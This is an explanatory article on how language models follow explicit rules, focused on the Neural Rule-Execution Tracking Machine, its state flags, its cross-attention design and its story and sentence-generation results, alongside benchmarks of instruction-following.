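# Neural rule-execution tracking and whether language models follow explicit rules

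## What does it mean for a text generator to follow a rule?

A text generator, such as the language model behind a chatbot, often receives explicit rules along with its task, such as to use certain words, make the second sentence 15 words long, or never disclose a password. Research on rule-following in text generation studies how well the output keeps to such rules and which methods improve it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Rule-Execution Tracking Machine For Transformer-Based Text Generation*, proposed a module called NRETM, in which small programs check progress on each rule at every step of writing and pass the results to the neural network. Today's general assistants receive their rules in ordinary language, usually with no such module attached. Whether they follow those rules depends partly on what "follow" means.

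### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with probability 0.33 and "your" with probability 0.15.

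Decoding turns these probabilities into text. A program picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. The simplest version never changes earlier tokens, so once a sentence has reached sixteen words, the program cannot shorten it to meet a length limit.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token each time, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the few with the best scores. Course slides from the University of Washington, *Large Language Models*, describe beam search as an approximate search for the best whole sequence, whereas greedy decoding finds only the best next step.

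Most current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that can have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the input and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder generates the output token by token. GPT, Claude and Llama have only a decoder, so the prompt and the answer form one continuous text. Wang and colleagues worked with models that have both, such as Google's T5.

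In a model with both an encoder and a decoder, cross-attention connects the two. At each step the decoder compares its current vector with the vector of every input token, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information attached to the input tokens. If the input contains the rule "mention snow", cross-attention is how "snow" affects the next word.

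Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In one form, instruction tuning, the examples are instructions paired with suitable responses. Because of this training, an assistant told to "answer in one sentence" gives a one-sentence answer instead of continuing the prompt as if it were a document.

### Writing a rule as a formula

A rule explicitly states what an output or an action must or must not be. A constraint is a rule about the output itself, and someone can judge whether the output satisfies or violates it. "Do not open the attachment" is a rule but not a constraint, because it concerns an action. A verifier is a program that checks whether a finished output satisfies a constraint. When no program can check this, as with a friendly tone, researchers often use a second language model, called an LLM judge.

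To make a constraint checkable, one writes it with predicates. A predicate is a true-or-false test with arguments: Copy(car) is true if the output contains "car" and false otherwise. The example that Wang and colleagues use makes three demands on a text: its second sentence must contain "apple", that same sentence must be 15 words long, and its sixth sentence must contain either "orange" or "oranges". As a formula the request reads:

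InSen(apple, 2) ∧ SenLen(2, 15) ∧ (InSen(orange, 6) ∨ InSen(oranges, 6))

InSen tests whether a word occurs in a given sentence, and SenLen tests whether a sentence has a given length. The sign ∧ means AND, so the whole expression is true only if both sides are true. The sign ∨ means OR, so one true side is enough. The sign ¬ means NOT and swaps true and false.

Here is an invented text to try it on:

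> Maya kept a small stall by the harbour. Every morning she set one green apple on the counter for the first customer's child. Rain kept most people away that day. At noon a boy came in. He had no money. She gave him two oranges and closed early.

The second sentence contains "apple", so the first predicate is true. It has 15 words, so the second is also true. InSen(orange, 6) is false if the program compares whole words (a program that searched for a string of letters would find "orange" inside "oranges"). InSen(oranges, 6) is true, which makes the bracketed expression and the whole formula true. If "green" were deleted, the second sentence would have 14 words, making the second predicate and the whole formula false even though the fruit words would be unchanged.

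Suppose the request also bans "rain" from the fourth sentence. That adds ∧ ¬InSen(rain, 4). The word occurs in the third sentence but not the fourth, so InSen(rain, 4) is false, its negation is true, and the original text still passes.

The formula is in conjunctive normal form, a chain of brackets joined by AND with only ORs inside each bracket. Each bracket is called a clause. Lu, West and colleagues (2020) use the same form for a rival method in *NEUROLOGIC DECODING*, and point out that any formula built from AND, OR and NOT can be written this way. This includes conditional rules. For example, "If the text mentions a price, it must name the currency" becomes ¬Price ∨ Currency, which means the text either mentions no price or names the currency. A text about gardening that never mentions money therefore satisfies the rule.

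### What the generator needs on record

A ban and a word count are both predicates that are either true or false of a text, but they require quite different things of the generator while it is still writing.

| Kind of constraint | Example | What must be available at each step |
|---|---|---|
| A word to include | Mention "snow" | Whether the word has appeared yet |
| A word to avoid | Never write "snow" | Only the banned word |
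| An order | "Hated" before "stupid" | Which of the words have appeared |
| A running count | Exactly 15 words | How many words there are so far, or how many are left |
| A format | Answer in JSON, a notation for structured data | Which brackets and quotation marks are still open |
| A tone | Sound friendly | The tone asked for; there is no single point at which a program could tick it off |

A rule that forbids a word applies in the same way at the first token and the five-hundredth. If the word spans two or three tokens, a program checking the rule has to look back only one or two tokens. Lu and colleagues describe a rule's possible states by whether later text can change them. A ban starts out satisfied and is permanently violated by one use of the word, while a requirement to include a word starts out unsatisfied and is permanently satisfied by one use.

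A count behaves differently, because a rule such as "exactly 15 words" is unmet at 14 words, met at 15, and impossible to meet at 16. If a sentence so far ends in "on the counter", the next token must be a full stop if those are words 13 to 15, but not if they are words 8 to 10. The last few tokens are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine the right choice. The count can be worked out from the full text so far, which the decoder has access to, but the network must either do this again at each step or get the number from somewhere else. In NRETM, a program calculates the number of words left and supplies it.

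A ban can be hard to follow even though it requires no running record. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports compliance rates for simple bans, each measured over 120 responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, always followed "no semicolon" but followed "no colon" in only 65.8% of responses, because it kept writing headings of the form "Step 1:". The difficulty came from a habit learned in training, so keeping a tally would not have helped.

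### One constraint or all of them

Most requests contain several constraints, so compliance can be scored in two ways. The per-constraint rate is the share of constraints that the outputs satisfy. The all-constraints rate is the share of outputs that satisfy all their constraints.

If ten outputs have three constraints each and 27 of the 30 constraints hold, the per-constraint rate is 90%. The all-constraints rate, the share of outputs that satisfy every constraint, is also 90% if the three misses fall in one output, but 70% if they fall in three different outputs. When every output has the same number of constraints, the all-constraints rate cannot exceed the per-constraint rate, and it tends to fall as the number of constraints per output grows. If each constraint held independently with probability p, an output with k constraints would satisfy them all with probability pᵏ, or about 59%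 for p = 0.9 and k = 5.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, reported both rates. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a program can check. The 2023 version of GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.76% and 43.07%. Zhou and colleagues call the two rates instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, while *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) calls a per-constraint rate "single constraint compliance". The per-constraint rate is the better guide to which kinds of rule go wrong, but someone who needs a usable document will care more about the all-constraints rate.

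### Hard and soft enforcement

Hard enforcement makes a violating output impossible, while soft enforcement only makes it less likely. A model gives each token v a raw score z(v) and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If a program sets a banned token's score to minus infinity, the token's probability becomes exactly zero, and no selection method can pick it. An instruction in the prompt to avoid the word may greatly reduce its probability, but not to zero. NRETM is also soft, because its programs supply information to the network without overriding its output.

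Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, compared prompting a model with forbidden words and blocking those words with a program. They used 194 Italian cards from the party game Taboo, where a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden ones. Google's small model Gemma 3 4B produced valid descriptions 91.2% of the time when its prompt listed the forbidden words, and 98.5% of the time when a program blocked their tokens. Almost all the remaining failures under blocking were descriptions that gave away the target word itself, which was not on the blocked list. Blocking therefore guarantees only the rule as programmed, which can be narrower than the rule of the game.

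In this literature, "hard" and "soft" can also describe the rules themselves. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses "hard constraints" for rules about length and keywords, and "soft constraints" for rules about method, style and structure. A keyword rule is hard in this sense even when its enforcement is soft.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

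Candussio and colleagues also ran the game without giving Gemma the list of forbidden words. When asked only to describe the word, Gemma happened to use no forbidden word in 34.0% of its descriptions. These descriptions conform to the rule, but the rule can't have caused them because it wasn't in the model's input. The instruction raised the rate to 91.2%, so one can credit it only with the increase of about 57 percentage points.

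Philosophers have long drawn this distinction. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, describes rule-following as a cluster of cases in which something general seems both to guide and to constrain what we do. The best-known puzzle about it comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies it to language models. In the puzzle, someone has never added a number as large as 57. Every sum she has done fits both addition and a function called "quus", which equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past answers, though all correct, therefore don't determine whether she should answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 plus 57.

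Anyone testing language models faces a modest version of the same problem. One sample prompt from Zhou and colleagues asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the instruction "Use less than 487 words". The sample response gives a name, a place and a year. It conforms to the instruction, but it would also conform to a limit of 50 words or a ban on semicolons, so it gives no evidence that the number 487 had any effect.

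On a demanding view, following a rule takes much more than conforming to it. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), it means taking part in a shared practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify one's performance, and a machine that reproduces the regularities of arithmetic does not thereby follow the rule of addition. No benchmark score could settle whether a model follows a rule in this sense. In a weaker sense, which is enough for most practical purposes, an output follows a rule if the rule was part of the reason the output conforms, so that a different rule would have led to a correspondingly different output. Even a thermostat meets this standard, but an experiment can test for it.

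The experiment changes only the rule and checks whether the output changes to match. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses prompt pairs that ask, for instance, for the first letter of a word and then for the last. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave models of the Qwen3.5 family multiple-choice questions twice, once with an instruction to pick the correct option and once with an instruction to pick an incorrect one. They counted only the questions that a model got right under the ordinary instruction, because a model that does not know the answer will often pick a wrong option anyway and appear to follow the changed instruction. On RACE-Middle, a set of school reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) still gave the correct answer to 95.72% of these questions when told to pick an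 incorrect one, against 4.15% for the largest (27 billion). Random picking among four options would give 25%. The small model was answering the question regardless of the instruction, and a test with only the ordinary instruction would have scored it as compliant on all of those items. Compliance did not improve quite uniformly with size. On one set of arithmetic problems, where the changed rule asked for twice the answer, the largest model ignored the rule more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

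A companion to this test keeps the rule and changes only its wording. The output should still conform, but *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) finds that it often does not. Models meet a word count in one phrasing and miss the same count in another, even though human readers broadly agree that the phrasings mean the same thing.

Most published scores involve neither test. An IFEval-style verifier returns true or false for a response and an instruction, without checking what the model would have written otherwise. Some benchmarks remove constraints that models satisfy by default. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) ran 100 tasks without each rule and kept the rule only if each of its LLM judges found that at least 70% of the responses violated it. This excluded rules such as "Answer in proper English". Without such a filter, high scores can mean very little. All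 seven models in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* scored above 99% on "use positive language", which assistants probably do without being asked.

Even conformity can be checked from the text only when breaking the rule would change the text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives "read each file individually" as an example of an instruction that can be broken without a visible change. A model that skipped half the files may produce a summary that looks the same as one from a model that read them all, and then a verifier that sees only the summary can't tell the two apart. Checking such a rule requires a record of the model's actions.

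## How does the Neural Rule-Execution Tracking Machine work?

NRETM keeps the running record needed to follow a rule such as "exactly 15 words". Wang and colleagues first described the module in a preprint, then in a substantially rewritten paper at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. Both versions describe the same design but differ in notation and a few important details.

### Earlier mechanisms, each for one rule

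Earlier researchers made generators follow a rule by changing either the decoding procedure, as NeuroLogic decoding does, or the network itself, with a mechanism designed for that one rule. The copy mechanism, from 2016, is designed for the rule that the output should include certain words from the input. It adds a second pathway to the network, which learns where to copy input words into the output. This is useful in dialogue systems because people in conversation often repeat names and even long phrases. The coverage mechanism, also from 2016, is designed for the machine translation rule that each source phrase should correspond to exactly one phrase of the translation, so that the translator neither skips nor repeats anything. Wang and colleagues point out that each such mechanism has to be designed separately and that several are difficult to combine.

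NRETM's closest predecessor is *Mention Flags (MF)*, by Wang, Wood and colleagues (2021), a group that overlaps with NRETM's. MF gives each input token a flag, which is 0 if the token is not part of a constraint, 1 if the output must mention it but has not done so yet, and 2 once the output has mentioned it. In one of the paper's examples, the input is "name Tetas area South Bank", where "name" and "area" are only labels, so the flags start as 0 1 0 1 1. They become 0 2 0 1 1 after the words "Tetas is located", and 0 2 0 2 2 after "in the South Bank".

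The flags for "South" and "Bank" change together because the two words form one constraint. In the sentence "I put my washing in the new washing machine", a program that reacted to single words would wrongly count the first "washing" towards the constraint "washing machine". If "washing" and "washing machine" are both required, the program waits for one more word before it changes the flag for "washing". Users can also decide what counts as a mention. In a restaurant task, for example, "welcome children" satisfies the constraint "family friendly".

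Wang and colleagues tested whether changing the flags mattered by merging values 1 and 2, so that a required word kept the same flag throughout. On CommonGen, a task in which a model must write one sentence containing all the words it receives, the per-constraint rate fell from 99.6% to 94.5%, slightly below the 95.6% of the same T5 model without flags. Every input word in CommonGen is required, so a flag that never changes carries no information. In an image-captioning task, only some of the input labels are required, so constant flags still showed which ones were. The rate there was 87.2% with constant flags, compared with 47.5% without flags and 98.3% with flags that changed.

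Mention Flags can only record whether a word has appeared. They cannot record that eleven words are left, or that the text has reached the sentence where a word belongs. NRETM replaces the single test with any program someone can write, and replaces the three numbers with a short string.

### Six predicates as six programs

Each predicate in NRETM has its own small Python program. The program takes the predicate's arguments and the text so far, and returns a status. The network never receives the code, only the status, which in the preprint has four possible values:

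- N: the predicate does not concern this input token.
- 0: the text does not satisfy the predicate.
- 1: the predicate is in progress.
- 2: the text satisfies the predicate.

A program can add an intermediate value, such as the number of tokens left. What "in progress" means depends on the predicate.

| Predicate | True if | Status is 1 when | Intermediate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy(x) | The text contains x | Never, since a phrase cannot be partly copied | None |
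| InSen(x, k) | Sentence k contains x | The text is in sentence k and x has not appeared | None |
| Order(a, b) | a comes before b | a has appeared and b has not | None |
| TranslatedOnce(i) | The translation renders source sentence i exactly once | The translation is in its own sentence i | None |
| Len(i, l) | Sentence i has length l | The text is in sentence i | l minus the length so far |
| StopWordCount(i, s) | Sentence i has s stop words (very common words such as "the") | The text is in sentence i | s minus the stop words so far |

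TranslatedOnce serves much the same purpose as the coverage mechanism, but its program only compares i with the number of the sentence that the translation has reached. When the translation moves on to its third sentence, the program returns 2 for the second source sentence, whatever the second translated sentence contains. Wang and colleagues present this as an assumption in the conference version, and they add a marker to the end of each training sentence so that the program can count sentences. The predicate therefore only keeps the translation in step with the source, one sentence at a time.

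In the story experiments, Len counts tokens, which may be punctuation marks. The preprint gives the length of "Sam was on the longest grocery trip of his life." as 11, for ten words and the full stop. If Len applied the same count to the request for a second sentence of 15 words, a sentence of 14 words and a full stop would satisfy the program, but a verifier that counts only words would reject it.

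### From statuses to a state matrix

The logic tracker runs all the programs after each token. For every input token, it joins the statuses of all the predicates into a string called the state flag. The flags of all input tokens at one decoding step form one column of the state matrix.

The model receives the rules as part of its input, written as ordinary text such as "Copy(stone) & Copy(knife)". The rules use "&", "||" and "not" because T5's vocabulary lacks ∧, ∨ and ¬. Since the rules are input text, the words "stone" and "knife" each have a row in the matrix, and so do the signs between them. In the comparisons, the T5 model without NRETM receives the same expression, so the two models differ only in the tracking.

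In the preprint's main example, the output must contain "car" and "snow" and be 9 tokens long. The model writes "The woman cannot drive her car in the snow". With the matrix turned on its side, so that each row is a decoding step, the flags are:

| Token to be chosen | Flag for "car" | Flag for "snow" | Flag for every other input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 N (1,9) | N 0 (1,9) | N N (1,9) |
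| woman | 0 N (1,8) | N 0 (1,8) | N N (1,8) |
| cannot | 0 N (1,7) | N 0 (1,7) | N N (1,7) |
| drive | 0 N (1,6) | N 0 (1,6) | N N (1,6) |
| her | 0 N (1,5) | N 0 (1,5) | N N (1,5) |
| car | 0 N (1,4) | N 0 (1,4) | N N (1,4) |
| in | 2 N (1,3) | N 0 (1,3) | N N (1,3) |
| the | 2 N (1,2) | N 0 (1,2) | N N (1,2) |
| snow | 2 N (1,1) | N 0 (1,1) | N N (1,1) |
| End marker | 2 N 2 | N 2 2 | N N 2 |

The first position in each flag shows the status of Copy(car), the second that of Copy(snow) and the third that of the length. The flag for "car" has N in second position because Copy(snow) does not concern "car". The length concerns only the output, not any particular input word, so its status appears in every flag.

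Each flag describes the text as it stands before the model chooses the token in that row. The status of Copy(car) is therefore still 0 while the model chooses "car", and it changes to 2 before the model chooses "in". When the model chooses the eighth token, the flags show that two tokens remain and that "snow" is still missing, so "the snow" fits exactly. After the ninth token, all three predicates have reached 2, and the model ends the text.

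The second example has one predicate, Len(2,5), which requires the second sentence to have length 5. The text is "Hello Everyone ! The second sentence is short".

| Token to be chosen | Hello | Everyone | ! | The | second | sentence | is | short | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 5 | 1 4 | 1 3 | 1 2 | 1 1 | 2 |

During the first sentence the status is 0, because the rule does not apply yet. The exclamation mark closes that sentence, so the program returns 1 with five tokens to go. The number falls by one with each token. When "short" is added as the fifth token, the status becomes 2. This illustration is slightly simpler than the program in the preprint, which also attaches a number to the other two statuses ("0 5" at the start and "2 0" at the end) and returns 2 only after something closes the second sentence.

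With many predicates, the flags would become long strings made up mostly of Ns. To shorten them, the preprint lets two predicates share one position if they are of the same kind and concern different input tokens. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues shorten the flags further by having each cell hold only the status of the predicate that the input token belongs to, and they give signs such as "&" a status of their own. They also rename the statuses as S0 through S3, where S3 means "satisfied", and call the matrix the Control Progress Matrix.

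### How the flags enter the network

A neural network works on vectors, so NRETM must convert each flag into one. Mention Flags needed only a table with one learned vector for each of its three values. An NRETM flag such as "2 N (1,3)" contains numbers that can vary widely, so a table with an entry for every possible string would be impractical. NRETM instead treats the flag as text. The model's own tokenizer splits it into tokens, a single-layer transformer encoder turns these into vectors, and the module averages them into one vector h<sub>ij</sub> for input token i at decoding step j. The encoder is small, and NRETM's additions amount to 0.9% of the model's parameters, according to the preprint.

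Two linear maps then turn each h<sub>ij</sub> into a pair of vectors:

m<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> = W<sub>k</sub>h<sub>ij</sub> + b<sub>k</sub>  and  m<sup>v</sup><sub>ij</sub> = W<sub>v</sub>h<sub>ij</sub> + b<sub>v</sub>

The matrices W and the vectors b are learned during training. The two results enter the decoder's cross-attention:

e<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>j</sub> · (k<sub>i</sub> + m<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>) / √d

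a<sub>ij</sub> = exp(e<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>r</sub> exp(e<sub>rj</sub>)

o<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> (v<sub>i</sub> + m<sup>v</sup><sub>ij</sub>)

Here q<sub>j</sub> is the query, a vector that the decoder computes from the text so far. Each input token i has a key k<sub>i</sub>, which the decoder compares with the query, and a value v<sub>i</sub>, which holds the information to pass on. The score e<sub>ij</sub> measures how well token i matches the query, and a<sub>ij</sub> is the resulting weight. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from growing with d. The output o<sub>j</sub> is the weighted average of the values, which the decoder uses to compute the next token's probabilities. Without the two m terms, these are the equations of ordinary cross-attention.

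The flag acts in two places. The key term m<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> changes an input token's score, and therefore its share of attention. For example, if "car" and "snow" are the only input tokens and have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.5. If the network has learned to lower a word's score by 2 once it has been mentioned, then after "car" appears, its weight drops to about 0.12 and the weight of "snow" rises to 0.88. (These numbers are invented, and the network learns from examples whether the flag should raise or lower the score.) The value term m<sup>v</sup><sub>ij</sub> adds the status itself to the information passed on. A countdown needs the value term because "three tokens left" is useful to the decoder whichever input word gets the most attention.

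The equations come from an older technique that represents how far apart two tokens are in a transformer by adding a vector for each distance. This is why Wang and colleagues say they inject the state matrix as "relative positions". Each state flag describes a pair, as a distance does, but the pair is one input token and one decoding step. Cross-attention computes one score for each such pair, so the score matrix and the state matrix have the same size.

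A simpler design would feed the flags to the main encoder together with the input, but the encoder would then have to process the whole input again after every token, and training could no longer handle all the steps of an output in parallel. Wang and colleagues also tried joining the flags to the encoder's output and found that this contributed little. In the work on Mention Flags, they tested a version that adds a single number to each attention score in place of the two vectors. On CommonGen it satisfied 97.1% of the constraints, against 99.6% for the version with vectors. A single number can change how much attention each input word gets, but not the information the model takes from that word.

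### Training and use

In training, the rules come from texts that already satisfy them. For the story task, a program extracts key phrases from each five-sentence story and records their order, the sentence each one occurs in, and the length of the sentences. These facts become the rule, and the story becomes its reference output. The logic tracker then processes the story and fills in the state matrix one column at a time. Each column depends only on earlier tokens, so the model can learn to predict every token in parallel, without access to the tokens that follow it.

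Training adjusts the flag encoder, the two linear maps and part of the language model, but not the programs. Wang and colleagues freeze the decoder's feed-forward layers and its self-attention, which relates output tokens to one another, but they train the cross-attention, which receives the flags. They describe no separate penalty for breaking a rule. The model learns to use the flags only because they help it predict the next word of the reference text. For example, a countdown at "1 1" is a strong clue that a full stop comes next.

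When the model is in use, there is no reference text, so the matrix starts with a single column for the empty text. After each new token, the tracker runs the programs on the text so far and appends a column. The model then uses the enlarged matrix to compute the next token.

Rules with OR need special treatment. For a clause such as Len(i, l) ∨ StopWordCount(i, s), a third of the training stories satisfy only the length, a third only the stop-word count, and the rest both. When one half is meant to fail, its number is made up. In the preprint, the tracker follows each half separately. One example requires "smoke", either "blow" or "blowing", and either "pipe" or "pipes". The output "smoke blowing from a pipe" satisfies the rule, but "blow" and "pipes" are still at 0 when it ends. According to the conference version, preliminary experiments showed that this kind of tracking trained the model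 not to complete its constraints. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the tracker to count every predicate in an OR clause as satisfied once one of them is.

The same version says that a user can add a new predicate just by writing a program for it, which seems too optimistic. A program for rhyme would produce correct flags, but a network that wasn't trained on them would not have learned to respond with a rhyme. New combinations of the six existing predicates are more likely to work, because the network has already learned how to respond to each one.

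### Does the design compel the model to satisfy the rules?

The equations don't prevent the model from choosing a token that breaks a rule, but Wang and colleagues argue that training creates "a powerful implicit compulsion" to satisfy every rule. Every training output is finite and ends with all its flags at "satisfied", so the model learns that it must eventually produce the end marker, but not before every rule is satisfied.

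The first premise holds for Mention Flags, where the argument originated. If a required word has no match in the reference, the tracker relabels it as "not a constraint", so all the remaining flags reach 2 by the end. The premise is less certain for NRETM. The "smoke" example contradicts it because two of its predicates are still at 0 when the text ends, though the conference version corrected that example.

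InSen is another exception, at least in the program that the preprint prints. That program returns 1 if the text is in the required sentence and the phrase has not appeared, 2 if the text is in that sentence and the phrase has appeared, and 0 in all other cases. Take the story about Maya's fruit stall and the predicate InSen(apple, 2). The status is 0 during the first sentence, 1 from the start of the second, and 2 once "apple" is there. When the third sentence begins it returns to 0 and stays there, although the story satisfies the predicate. Even a phrase required in the last sentence would lose its 2 before the end marker, if the final full stop closes that sentence as the exclamation mark did in the Len example. (The program also searches the whole text so far and not just the required sentence. If "apple" had occurred in the first sentence, the status would be 2 as soon as the second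 began, and the model would get no sign that the word was still needed there.)

The return to 0 probably does little harm to the story, because nothing written after the second sentence can add a word to that sentence, but it does undermine the argument. If the experiments used the program as printed, the end marker regularly appeared alongside flags of 0, so a 0 did not signal to the model that it should keep writing. The definitions in the conference version remove this behaviour. S3 there means that the text so far satisfies the predicate, so InSen(apple, 2) should stay at S3 to the end, and Wang and colleagues state that all entries do reach S3. However, the main article prints no code for the six predicates, so we can't tell from it whether the program itself changed.

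Negated predicates raise a related difficulty. When a story obeys ¬InSen(rain, 4), the flag for InSen(rain, 4) never changes to "satisfied", and neither version describes a reversed flag for such cases. The model would have to learn from the word "not" in the rule that this flag should not change.

Even if all flags had reached "satisfied" in every training example, the model would have learned only that the end marker is very improbable while a flag is unmet, because soft enforcement never makes it impossible. The conference version describes the matrix as "input features" and acknowledges that the generator may stop before completing all constraints. It puts the chance of this in its experiments at less than 1%. That figure can't cover every kind of violation, since between 21% and 35% of the stories with sentence-length rules in the same paper broke at least one constraint.

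Holding back the end marker can't fix a sentence that is already too long. Suppose a sentence must have 15 tokens, including its full stop, and 14 are in place. The flag is "1 1", and the only correct choice is the full stop. If the model picks another word, the flag becomes "1 0". If it then ends the sentence, the sentence has 16 tokens, and the program returns 0 with a remainder of −1 for the rest of the text. The decoder can't delete a token, and further sentences would not shorten this one. Training also gives the model little preparation for this situation, because when predicates are joined only by AND, the required lengths come from the reference texts, which never exceed them.

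The pressure to satisfy every rule before stopping can therefore work only while later text can still satisfy the rule. If "snow" is missing under Copy(snow), any later sentence can include it, so postponing the end gives the model another chance. Len, StopWordCount and InSen can no longer be satisfied once the sentence ends, so success depends on the model choosing well at each step, with the flag as a guide.

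## What did the tracking experiments show?

NRETM can only influence the choice of each token, so experiments are needed to show how often it produces a correct text. Wang and colleagues tested it on three tasks: writing five-sentence stories that meet given requirements, writing one sentence that uses given words, and translating talks from Chinese into English. In each task, they compared a fine-tuned model with and without NRETM. According to the preprint, both versions had the same input and the same frozen layers, so a difference in their results should come from the tracking.

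The preprint and the conference version report different figures for the stories and the sentences. The broad pattern is the same, but the conference figures don't support a few of the preprint's conclusions.

### Stories made to order

The stories come from ROCStories, a collection of short accounts of everyday events, with 98,162 stories for training and 1,871 for testing. The model was T5-Base, which has about 220 million parameters. Each score is the share of generated stories that meet every constraint, so a story with one wrong sentence length counts as a failure.

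| Rule for the story | T5 (preprint) | NRETM (preprint) | T5 (conference) | NRETM (conference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases in given sentences (two phrases in the preprint, four in the conference version) | 98.7% | 98.8% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Four phrases in a given order | 97.0% | 97.4% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Two phrases in given sentences, each sentence with a given length | 18.5% | 84.5% | 15.0% | 78.8% |
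| Two phrases in given sentences; one sentence with a given length or stop-word count; a third phrase banned from the other | 23.5% | 49.4% | 32.4% | 70.0% |
| Two phrases in given sentences, each sentence with a given length or stop-word count | 11.0% | 35.9% | 18.7% | 64.7% |

T5 could place and order phrases almost without help. Its success rate fell sharply when it also had to control sentence length, even though its input included the required lengths. Adding the countdown recovered most of the loss.

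T5 was usually close, however. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues also scored the last three rules with a tolerance of one or two tokens or stop words:

| Rule | Model | Exact | Within 1 | Within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lengths | T5 | 18.5% | 67.6% | 89.2% |
| | NRETM | 84.5% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| One length or stop-word count, with a ban | T5 | 23.5% | 56.5% | 78.6% |
| | NRETM | 49.4% | 76.1% | 89.9% |
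| Two lengths or stop-word counts | T5 | 11.0% | 44.9% | 76.2% |
| | NRETM | 35.9% | 64.4% | 82.1% |

For the rule with two lengths, NRETM's lead shrinks from 66 percentage points to about 10 when errors of up to two are allowed. Someone who wants a sentence of roughly 12 words would therefore gain little from the tracker. Wang and colleagues point out that a tolerance of two is generous in this corpus, because the average sentence has only 7.3 stop words. A model that ignored the requested number and wrote sentences of ordinary length would probably also come within two fairly often, but the preprint doesn't include such a model for comparison.

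The scores for single predicates confirm that length was the obstacle. Under the rule with two lengths, both models put each phrase in the right sentence at least 99% of the time. T5 gave one sentence the right length in 38.0% of stories and the other in 36.2%, compared with 89.7% and 91.2% for NRETM.

### Why either/or rules went worse

NRETM satisfied the preprint's fourth rule in only 49.4% of stories, although it got single lengths right about 90% of the time. The rule has one either/or clause, and the model obeyed the other parts almost perfectly. An either/or clause, such as one requiring a sentence to have 13 tokens or 6 stop words, should be easier to satisfy than the length requirement alone, because hitting the length is enough.

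The likely cause is the training data. A third of the training stories for an either/or clause deliberately missed the stated length, so the countdown was no longer a dependable clue to where the sentence would end. Stop words were harder still. Under the fourth rule NRETM hit the stop-word count in 43.2% of stories, and under the fifth in about 28%. The program counts stop words correctly, but the network has to know which of the words it might write next are stop words, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is what it found difficult. (One pair of figures doesn't fit together. Under the fourth rule NRETM hit the length in 50.7% of stories, which should put the overall score at 50.5% or more, above the reported 49.4%.)

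In the conference version, the tracker counts the whole clause as satisfied once one half is, and NRETM's two scores rise to 70.0% and 64.7%. The correction can't explain all of the increase, because plain T5 has no tracker and its scores rose too, by about 8 or 9 points. But NRETM's lead over T5 grew from about 25 points on each rule to 38 and 46, as one would expect if the correction helped.

In one example from the preprint, the second sentence of a story had to contain "could buy one" and have 13 tokens or 6 stop words. T5 wrote "I asked my mom if I could buy one", which has 10 tokens, counting the full stop, and four stop words. NRETM wrote "I went to the store to see if I could buy one", which meets both targets. In the next sentence of NRETM's story, the narrator goes to the store again to buy a computer. Wang and colleagues say that in this task they cared more about the rules than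 about the quality of the story.

The stories stayed about as similar to the reference stories as before. On ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, the two models scored within half a point of each other on every rule in the conference version. The one exception was the ordering rule, where BLEU-1, another overlap measure, fell from 51.4 to 47.5.

### Is it the flags that do the work?

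In one of two further tests of how the gain comes about, Wang and colleagues joined the flags to the encoder's output instead of feeding them into cross-attention. This version followed the rule with two sentence lengths in 14.2% of stories, compared with 15.0% for T5 without tracking and 78.8% for the full design. Calculating the number of remaining tokens is therefore not enough, and the network must also receive that number in a form it can learn to use.

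In the second test, Wang and colleagues trained both models only on stories whose required phrases belonged in the third, fourth or fifth sentence, then asked them to put phrases in the first and second. T5 still mentioned 95.7% of the phrases but put only 19.7% in the right sentence, about what it would get by picking one of the five sentences at random. NRETM mentioned 98.3% and put 97.7% in the right sentence.

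T5's training did not include "1" or "2" as a position, so it had no way to learn how to handle them. For NRETM the position hardly matters, because the program does the comparison and the flag changes to "in progress" in the same way whichever sentence the rule names. This is the best evidence that the model follows the flags and hasn't just memorised the kinds of story that go with certain rules. The evidence covers only new numbers in a familiar predicate, though, and Wang and colleagues report no test with a predicate missing from training.

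### Required words in one sentence

The second task was CommonGen, where the required words are concepts from an everyday scene. For "stone", "explain", "knife" and "sharpen", plain T5 wrote "a man is sharpening a knife on a stone", which leaves out "explain". NRETM wrote "a man explains how to sharpen a knife on a stone".

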